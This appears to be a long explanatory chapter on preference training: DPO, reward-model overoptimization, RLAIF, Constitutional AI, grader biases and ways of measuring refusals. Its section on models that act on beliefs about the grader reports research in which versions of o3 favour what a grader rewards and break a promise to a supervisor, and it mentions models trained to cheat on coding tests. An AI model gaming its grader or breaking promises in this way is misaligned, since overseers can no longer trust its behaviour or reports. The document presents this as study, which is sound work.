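Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The update is stronger when the policy's implied scores rank the two answers wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

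DPO needs only the policy and the frozen starting model. The policy writes no answers during training, so it learns from a fixed set of comparisons. If it begins to favour answers unlike any in that set, no reward model or judge evaluates them.

Recent open models often combine these methods. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with GRPO in 2025. Later that year, the Allen Institute for AI trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3 with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning based on GRPO.

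### When a higher score means a worse answer

All these methods make the policy better at satisfying an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. Overoptimization begins when the reward score keeps rising but the quality of the answers falls. Lambert, in course slides on RLHF, describes the usual pattern, in which the training run looks healthy because the reward is climbing, while results on other evaluations peak and then decline.

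Anthropic found that for much of each training run, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence. The researchers' mathematical explanation is that while the policy is close to its starting point, reward changes in proportion to the size of the change in the policy, but the KL divergence grows with the square of that size.

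To find when the scores became unreliable, researchers split their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained policies against one reward model and checked the answers with the other. The two models agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher average scores than the one held back, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the model it was trained against. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. The test would miss any error that both models shared, such as a bias toward confident answers learned from the same group of workers.

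### The curves of Gao and colleagues

Measuring real quality throughout a training run would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" reward model, treating its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimised answers against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really improving.

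They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

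reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b describes how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Under the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = a / 2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

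Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the policy could gain more before quality fell. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy had less to gain because its answers were better to begin with, but it did not overoptimize any sooner.

In these experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the KL penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

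They attributed most of the decline in quality to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to reward length may lead the policy to write answers so long that extra length no longer helps. If the proxy's errors were simple random noise, optimising against it would improve answers less than the scores indicated, but it would not make them worse.

The gold model is itself only a model of what labelers chose, so these curves show how the proxy fails to match the gold model, but not how the labels differ from what people want. If the labelers wrongly prefer "Sydney", the gold model may reward that answer too, and the answer would then count as an improvement in the experiment.

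DPO removes the reward model but is still prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods and used GPT-4 to judge the quality of the answers. The results fit well with the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence, but it did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

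### Limits on the gain, and fresh comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves change with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain in quality grew roughly as

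√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The rule fitted their measurements closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation.

According to this rule, extra comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41%. The rule also suggests that the policy's permitted divergence should grow in proportion to log M, because optimising beyond that point brings no further gain and risks making the answers worse. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a method that reweights the starting model's answers by their scores. Gao and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a developer could not apply the same limit in nats directly to PPO.

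New comparisons can improve a policy even without increasing the total number, because they can cover the answers that the policy has learned to write. Anthropic retrained its reward models and policies about once a week on fresh judgements of its latest models. To test whether this helped, it ran a controlled experiment with two training runs that used similar numbers of comparisons. One used about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the early models. The other used about 15,000 of those, 15,000 comparisons of answers picked by a reward model, and 15,000 of answers from policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

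Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that if a policy covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, its final gold score will be b × d × log k higher than in one round. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, but the Anthropic data showed that good answers are harder to tell apart.

### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

A policy can exploit a reward model without representing it in any way. Stories that used the word "galactic" scored well, so training made them more common, and this is enough to explain why the word kept appearing. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

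More recent models do sometimes reason about how a grader will score them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. A version from late in training reasoned that it should output an even number and answered "4".

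A single example like this could mislead, and a model may recognise an instruction about graders as a test. The researchers, at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, therefore changed what the model believed before testing it. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as manuals and news articles, that described OpenAI's automatic code grader as rewarding single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership as wanting double ones. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often each used single quotation marks. If both copies followed what the grader supposedly rewarded, the model was putting the grader above its developer. The documents described opposing preferences because a model that learned only about the grader might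 infer that everyone else wanted the same thing.

They applied this method to four versions of o3, from early to late in one capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader increased during training, whether the alternative was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those alternatives against each other, the model's preference changed comparatively little.

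The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also gives results for honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its work only by using it. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership demanded honesty, and others had learned the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
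|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any documents, the late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished did not make it much more dishonest. It became mostly honest after learning that the grader wanted honesty, even though its leadership supposedly wanted the opposite. The results were similar on a second task, which involved falsifying reports.

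To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. The measure seems to respond to training that rewards cheating, but the evidence that the shift grows during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

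These results bear only indirectly on preference training. Højmark and colleagues count a reward model as a kind of grader, and they argue that tracking what a grader rewards is a good strategy under almost any reward, which would also cover RLHF and RLAIF. But the documents described an automatic code grader, and nearly all the tests involved code. Coding tasks often contain plain clues about how a program will check them, such as a file of tests, and chat prompts usually don't, so preference training may encourage this habit less. The researchers limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, and suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF might be most sensitive to rewards in conversation.

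Developers now often train one model on both kinds of reward, as NVIDIA does. A habit learned on code could therefore carry over to chat, though this experiment did not test that. A model with such a habit might refuse the wifi request because it expected a grader to reward refusals. It would look as safe in testing as a model that refused for the neighbour's sake, but it might answer differently when it believed no grader was involved.

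## How an AI model supplies the judgements, and how well it does

RLAIF keeps the training methods described so far, but a language model compares the answers instead of a person. This makes comparisons cheap and fast, and a developer can write down what the judge should look for. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a survey, gives the usual view of the trade-off, calling human feedback "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback "low-noise, high-bias". Noise largely averages out over many comparisons, but bias remains because it pushes the reward model the same way each time.

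### Critique and revision

Anthropic's first assistants often gave evasive replies to sensitive questions, partly because crowdworkers had rewarded such replies. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a model that would decline harmful requests and explain why. They also wanted to state the aims of training in a short list of principles that anyone could read, since nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and work out their combined effect. They called the list a constitution.

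The procedure starts with a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful but not to avoid harm. For example, when asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommends a fictitious app called VeryEasyHack. A program then adds a fixed instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer. The model writes in its critique that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The program adds a second instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer strongly advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble. The program discards the critique and keeps the original request with the revised answer.

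The program repeats this until it has four revisions, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random. Most of the principles concern harm in general, but some are narrow, such as one about whether the answer suits young children, so the aim can change from one revision to the next. In an example about stealing from a grocery store, the model called the answer perfect in its second critique. In its fourth, it objected that frank talk of illegality might be too intense for children, and it left that talk out of the last revision.

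Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision usually removed most of the harm. Small models benefited from writing a critique first, but large models did almost as well without one. Using more principles did not make the revisions less harmful, as scored by a reward model trained on human comparisons, but it made them more varied.

The researchers applied the procedure to 182,831 red-team prompts. People wrote 42,496 of these and a model generated the rest. They then fine-tuned a base model on all the revisions, together with the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary requests. This is SFT with examples written by a model, and its main purpose is to prepare the policy for reinforcement learning.

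### Choosing between two answers

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each red-team prompt. Another model, the grader, receives the conversation, one principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B). This stage has its own set of 16 principles. One is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The grader's prompt ends with "The answer is:", and the program records the probabilities the grader gives to A and B as the next token. The grader was usually a base model, given a few worked examples of the task but no special training for it.

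This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, one for each prompt. The 135,296 helpfulness comparisons still came from people. Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on both sets, so about 57% of its training data came from an AI model. The rest of the training was the same as in RLHF.

People also influenced the harmlessness training. They wrote the principles, the worked examples and nearly a quarter of the red-team prompts, and the model that produced the first answers and revisions had been trained on human comparisons. The method removed only the human labels of harm. Crowdworkers still judged the resulting assistant less harmful than Anthropic's RLHF models, a result a later section examines.

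Before relying on a model's judgement, the researchers tested it on 438 pairs of answers, having already decided which answer in each pair was better. They wrote about half of the pairs for this test, intending them to be harder than the rest, and in some the model was supposed to reject an evasive answer. Accuracy rose with model size. When the largest models, with 52 billion parameters, reasoned in writing before choosing, they were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons.

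### Soft labels

A person's choice gives the reward model a hard label: 1 for the better answer and 0 for the other. A grader's probabilities can serve as labels directly, and labels of this kind are called soft. If the grader gives answer A a probability of p, the loss becomes

loss = −p × log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) × log sigmoid(r(B) − r(A))

This loss is lowest when the reward model also predicts p, which happens when A's score exceeds B's by log(p / (1 − p)). A soft label of 0.73 for the wifi refusal therefore has the same effect as 73 out of 100 people choosing it, and the score gap settles at 1.0.

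| Label for the better answer | Score gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 1 | no limit |

Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels than with hard ones. They suspected this was because the grader's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, so that answers it rated 80% likely to be better were better about 80% of the time.

The helpful model's probabilities were no longer well calibrated when the researchers, in a variant of the method, had it reason step by step in writing before choosing. The reasoning usually ended by naming one of the options, so the model then gave that option a probability near 100%, even in close cases. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the labels to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% helped more, so the researchers used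 the narrower range. This limit preserves which answer won but discards most of the information about how clearly it won, since labels of 65% and 99% both become 60%.

Some policies that trained for too long still became too harsh with users, and some added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to red-team prompts. The researchers reworded some of the written principles to steer the grader away from preachy or accusatory answers, and behaviour seemed to improve. With human labels, a change like that would require collecting new comparisons. Drawing a principle at random for each comparison also made the reward model more robust than using the same one throughout.

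People still have to choose the principles, however. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that principles as specific as these encode some of their designers' own preferences, whereas a typical RLHF instruction such as "avoid harmfulness" has too little content to do so. Bai and colleagues said they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and that a larger group of people should develop such principles in future.

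### Asking which answer is better

Constitutional AI changed the labels and the fine-tuning examples together, so it could not show how AI labels compare with human ones when everything else is equal. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made that comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024, first released in 2023). For each of three tasks (summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies), they took an existing set of human comparisons from OpenAI or Anthropic and had a language model label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a policy with a form of REINFORCE. The policies started from PaLM 2 XS, the smallest of three sizes of a Google model from 2023, and the main model supplying the AI labels was the largest, PaLM 2 L.

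The grader's prompt contains instructions, the Reddit post and two summaries, and ends with "Preferred Summary=". The program takes the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" and rescales them to add up to one.

The order of the answers can change which one the model prefers, a problem known as position bias. Lee and colleagues asked about each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, the middle-sized model for 21%, and PaLM 2 XS for 56%. When this happened, the largest model nearly always favoured the first position and the other two the second.

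To reduce the bias, the researchers averaged the two results. If the grader gives the wifi refusal a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the label is 0.7. If a grader gives 0.9 to whichever answer comes second, whatever their content, the average is 0.5 and the label doesn't show which answer is better.

The researchers also had the grader write an explanation first, which the program added to the prompt before reading the probabilities of "1" and "2". With detailed instructions and written reasoning, PaLM 2 L agreed with the human choices on 78.0% of summary pairs, up from 76.1% with a plain prompt. For helpfulness, reasoning raised agreement from 67.8% to 69.1%. For harmlessness, two worked examples gave the best result, raising agreement from 69.4% to 72.1%. However, eight worked examples lowered agreement on summaries to 69.8%, and averaging the verdicts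 from 16 different explanations also lowered it.

The grader's 78% agreement with human labelers looks as good as a person's, since people agree with one another on 73% to 77% of the summary comparisons. The figures are not quite comparable, because Lee and colleagues tested the grader only on pairs for which the human labelers had been confident. The grader's size affected agreement more than the wording of the prompt did. Agreement fell to 73.8% with the middle-sized model and to 62.7% with PaLM 2 XS.

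### RLAIF against RLHF

People then compared the finished policies with each other and with the SFT baseline. For harmless dialogue, they instead rated each reply separately as harmless or harmful, because many replies were equally safe.

| Result | As measured | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
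| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF preferred to SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless replies: SFT | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless replies: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless replies: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

On summaries and helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between RLAIF and RLHF. On harmless dialogue, RLAIF was significantly better.

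The last column estimates what the results would have been if the answers had been equally long. RLAIF and RLHF produced summaries averaging a little over 160 characters, against 132 for SFT. Length explains more than half of their lead over SFT on summaries, but little of it in helpful dialogue. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither method brought a meaningful improvement after the correction for length.

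The harmlessness result should be read with some caution. The raters judged only whether a reply was harmless, so an evasive reply would pass. The human labels came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, who often disagreed with the company's own researchers. RLAIF may have done better partly because these particular labels were noisy.

The reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels. On new human comparisons, their accuracy was 74.2% for summaries (against 79.3%), 67.8% for helpfulness (against 76.0%) and 69.7% for harmlessness (against 72.1%). The resulting policies nevertheless did as well or better. Among reward models trained on AI labels, too, higher accuracy did not guarantee better summaries. One trained on labels from a plain prompt was 77.9% accurate, but people preferred the summaries from the policy trained with the 74.2%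 model in 59% of comparisons. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well the resulting policy will perform.

Reading the summaries, the researchers found that the RLHF policy sometimes invented details, such as the post writer's age, where the RLAIF policy did not. The RLAIF policy sometimes wrote less fluently. A blind rating of 70 examples found no significant difference between the two policies in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

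### Scoring answers directly

A reward model trained on the starting model's answers becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues therefore tried doing without it. In their direct version of RLAIF, the grader reads each new answer during reinforcement learning and rates it from 1 to 10. The program takes the probability of each possible rating and computes the average:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

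Suppose the grader gives the wifi refusal a 20% chance of a 7, a 50% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 9. The score is 8.1. The program rescales scores to run from −1 to 1, so the reward is about 0.58.

The grader now has to read every answer the policy writes in training, so the researchers used the small PaLM 2 XS to save computation. People preferred the resulting summaries to the SFT baseline's 74% of the time. With the same grader and an ordinary reward model, the figure was 68%. When people compared summaries from the two methods, they preferred the direct version's 60% of the time, or 56% after adjustment for length.

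Ratings and comparisons can disagree, though. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that ratings of two answers disagreed with a direct ranking of the same two in 60% of comparisons, for both people and AI graders. Choosing between a 1–10 scale and a comparison therefore affects what the policy learns, as well as the cost. Direct scoring also removes one safeguard. A developer can check either a reward model or a grader against new human comparisons before training starts, but must trust the grader's ratings of answers that appear only later.

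### The cost, and mixing human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling a pair of summaries cost about $0.06 with an AI and $0.67 with a human. The AI figure used GPT-4's 2023 prices and included asking the model twice, with the order of the summaries swapped. The human figure used Google's price for human labelling. Neither figure included the cost of training labellers or setting up the system. Their estimate that AI labelling was over 10 times cheaper reflects prices at the time, which have since changed.

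Lee and colleagues combined AI labels, which are cheap, with human labels, which may be less biased, but the mixture did no better than human labels alone. They trained one reward model on both kinds of label for summaries. People preferred the resulting policy to SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers thought other designs might do better, such as using far more AI labels than human ones, or training with AI labels first and then collecting human comparisons of the improved policy's answers.

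Pooling human and AI labels treats them as equally good evidence of what people want. Later work tries to use the human labels to correct the AI ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes 2026 research that combines many biased AI labels with a small number of high-quality human ones, and gives conditions under which the combination recovers human preferences. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) studies training a small model on labelled comparisons, then using it to label a much larger set. In Constitutional AI, people judged helpfulness and a model judged harm.

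### Comparisons or better examples?

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* whether RLAIF needed the comparisons. Many open models of the time learned first from example answers by GPT-3.5 and then from comparisons by GPT-4, a much stronger model. Any improvement from the second step might only have made up for the weaker examples in the first.

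To test this, researchers used a fixed set of prompts to train several base models. They usually trained each model by SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then by DPO on GPT-4's comparisons of answers to the other 90%. GPT-4 then compared the finished model's answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. For most base models, adding DPO raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers alone.

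The researchers then fine-tuned the same base models on GPT-4's own answers to all the prompts, without any comparisons. These models did as well as the RLAIF models or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the examples and the comparisons, the comparisons added little or nothing. Using Claude instead of GPT-4 gave similar results.

A simple simulation with 100 possible answers of known quality suggests why. The strong model's answers were typically better than 80% of the possibilities, and the student's better than 40%. Copying the strong model worked better than learning from comparisons of the student's own answers, even though the comparisons reflected true quality, because the student rarely produced answers as good as the strong model's. The base model also limited performance. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of about 70% whether it learned from comparisons of its own answers or of Llama 7B's,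 while Llama 7B stayed below 48% with either set.

Sharma and colleagues did not conclude that AI feedback is useless, or that SFT could replace RLHF. People usually find it easier to judge a good answer than to write one, so their comparisons can contain information that the answers they write lack. But a strong language model can write a good answer about as easily as it can judge one, and judging may take more computation because the model has to read two answers.

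The objection applies to part of Lee and colleagues' work. Their main grader was much larger than the policy, and they did not test training the small model to copy the large model's summaries. But in another experiment, the grader and the starting policy were the same model, PaLM 2 XS. After training on its own 1–10 ratings, the model gave helpful replies that beat the starting model's 66% of the time, a gain that a stronger grader cannot explain.

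Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the finished models. They expected this to favour RLAIF, because GPT-4 had also supplied the training comparisons. It may also have favoured the models trained on GPT-4's answers, if a model rates text in its own style more highly.

### Graders that favour their own style

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of favouritism in *Preference Leakage*. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had each of the three large models judge the copies against one another. When GPT-4o and Gemini were the judges, a copy's win rate under the model it had learned from was 24% to 28% above the average of its win rates under the two. The effect was 16% to 22% for Gemini and Llama, and close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

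Those results are a reason to give more weight to tests with human judges, such as Lee and colleagues', even though they don't show how much of SFT's advantage in Sharma and colleagues' experiment came from style. In RLAIF the same bias would affect training. A grader that scores its own phrasing higher gives higher rewards to a policy that adopts it, and if the same grader is used in the final test, it would score that change as an improvement.

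Graders also favour their own answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that models rated their own text above other text that people considered equally good. The preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing, and it shifted when fine-tuning changed that ability.

A model can be right to prefer its own answer, if that answer is better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated justified from unjustified preferences by using mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check which answer was right. Models that answered well also judged well. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, the largest Qwen 2.5 model was correct about 97% of the times it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was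 right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. This tendency was generally stronger in more capable models, though they gave fewer wrong answers. It weakened when models wrote out long reasoning before giving a verdict.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, pointed out that a model may choose a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. They repeated four earlier experiments with a control. Where a grader's own answer had been wrong, they replaced it with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the grader to judge again. If the grader had chosen its own answer only because it didn't know the right one, it should prefer the substitute as often as it had preferred its own.

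The control explained all but 10.4% of the measured self-preference across 37,448 comparisons, and about half of the individual results lost their statistical significance. Some favouritism remained, especially in larger models. On factual questions, the largest Qwen 2.5 model gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62%, of which the control left 19 percentage points unexplained. With the control applied, there was also only limited evidence that written reasoning helps.

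These results help explain why graders make mistakes, but they matter less for training a reward model on the graders' labels. A label that ranks a wrong answer above a right one does the same damage whether the grader preferred its own style or didn't know the answer.

### Shared blind spots

Using a different model as the grader avoids direct self-preference, but the two models may still have the same gaps. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models' answers are. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions by chance, so the paper counts only agreement beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Its measure also distinguishes between models that give the same wrong answer and models that give different ones.

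Nine models then marked other models' written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without access to the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

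In RLAIF, an error shared by the grader and the policy can pass as a correct answer. If both models have learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, more comparisons from the same grader will reinforce the mistake. A human labeler may believe the same thing, but other labelers can disagree, and their disagreement shows up in the data.

A grader from an unrelated model family should help, but Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so current graders probably make fewer mistakes. If the trend has continued, a larger share of those mistakes will be ones that other models also make.

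Some methods use the grader's own answer to help it judge others. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model first answers the prompt, then criticises two other answers using its own as a reference, and picks one under a principle as general as "best for humanity". Policies trained on its choices improved on standard benchmarks. The approach should work best where the grader can answer well, because a wrong answer to a factual question would be a misleading reference.

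AI feedback is easier to justify for a request for help breaking into a wifi network than for a question about the capital of Australia. The grading model can detect from the text alone that an answer explains how to break into a network, and a written principle can specify which answer to prefer. But if the model hasn't learned a fact, such as Australia's capital, no principle can supply it.

### The written standards of 2026

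The 2022 constitution was a set of short instructions for a research experiment. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish much longer documents that describe how their models should behave.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It explains why the company wants certain behaviour, whereas the 2022 list mostly gave instructions. In the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic said that it uses the document at various stages of training. Claude uses it to produce training data, including conversations in which the constitution is relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. The two stages of Constitutional AI similarly produced revised answers for SFT and comparisons for the reward model.

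OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. When OpenAI first published the document in May 2024, it planned to use it as a guide for the researchers and human trainers who worked on RLHF, and to explore how far models could learn from it directly. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. It says it is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter.

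## How refusals and factual accuracy are measured

A document such as the Model Spec describes how a model should behave. To find out whether training produced that behaviour, a developer needs a set of prompts, a grader and a formula that turns the grades into a number. Changing any of these can change the result even if the model stays the same.

### Win rates and Elo scores

The win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's, with ties usually counting as half a win. Ouyang and colleagues compared all their models with the largest SFT model because its performance was near the middle of the range. Against a very weak opponent, every model would have won almost every time, making the differences between them hard to see. A win rate therefore means little unless the opponent is known. The largest InstructGPT model won 85% of its comparisons with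 plain GPT-3, but 71% when GPT-3 had a well-chosen prompt.

Results also depend on which prompts are used. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4's responses were preferred to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts from users. OpenAI had filtered out prompts with disallowed or sensitive content, so this figure gives almost no information about how either model would handle the wifi request.

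When there are many models, developers often convert the comparisons into Elo scores, a system that comes from chess:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo of B − Elo of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of comparisons, 200 points about 76%, and 400 points about 91%. The Elo scale uses the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, so a gap of 1.0 between two reward scores corresponds to about 174 Elo points. As with reward scores, only differences matter. Bai and colleagues set the score of their fine-tuned starting model to zero, then placed 24 model versions on the scale using about 18,400 comparisons by crowdworkers.

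An Elo lead shows how often one model wins, but not whether its answers are acceptable. If one model names five password-cracking tools and another names two, judges may consistently call the second less harmful, although both have helped with a break-in. Elo also assumes that a single ranking fits all the judgements. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can represent their choices.

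### Harmful answers

A grader can also judge each answer on its own. Lee and colleagues used this method to compare RLAIF with RLHF by harmless rate, the share of answers that the grader considers harmless. This measure ignores severity, so a rude remark counts as much as instructions for making a bomb.

Bai and colleagues measured the severity of harm on a scale from 0 to 4. Crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, then rated how well they had succeeded. The researchers trained a language model to predict these ratings and used it to score 256 answers to each of 64 hand-picked red-team prompts. This method measures harm without comparing one model to another, but the scores depend on what the workers regarded as success, and 64 prompts can cover only a few kinds of harm.

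The rate of harmful compliance is more specific:

harmful compliance = harmful requests the model helps with / all harmful requests

When the prompts contain tricks meant to get past a model's training (jailbreaks), researchers often call this the attack success rate. The grader has to decide what counts as help. A reply to the wifi request may begin with "Sure" and contain nothing usable, or begin with an apology and then list the tools. A program that searches for phrases such as "I can't" would get both wrong.

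Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that existing graders rated jailbreaks as more effective than human judges did. Their grader gives a refusal zero and scores any other reply on how specific and convincing it is. They also found that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable, so a jailbroken model may try to help but give poor instructions.

Developers sometimes report only the relative change in compliance. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. A model whose compliance rate fell from 50% to 9% and one whose rate fell from 5% to 0.9% would both show an 82% reduction, but the first would still help with ten times as many requests.

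### Toxicity scores

RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues introduced in 2020, contains about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages. A model continues each one, and Google's Perspective API classifier estimates how likely people are to find the continuation rude or disrespectful. A continuation usually counts as toxic if its score is at least 0.5.

Researchers summarize these scores in different ways. One measure is the share of all continuations that are toxic. Another, from the original paper, is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of the same opening is toxic. If each continuation independently had a 1% chance of being toxic, the first measure would be 1% and the second 22%.

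Toxicity scores also depend on the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but this advantage disappeared when they removed the request. Neither version of the test measures whether a model gives dangerous help, so a polite guide to breaking into a neighbour's network would have a low toxicity score.

### Refusal and over-refusal

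The measures of harm so far all reward refusal. As Bai and colleagues noted, an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless. A second test, on safe requests, is needed to detect this:

over-refusal = safe requests the model declines / all safe requests

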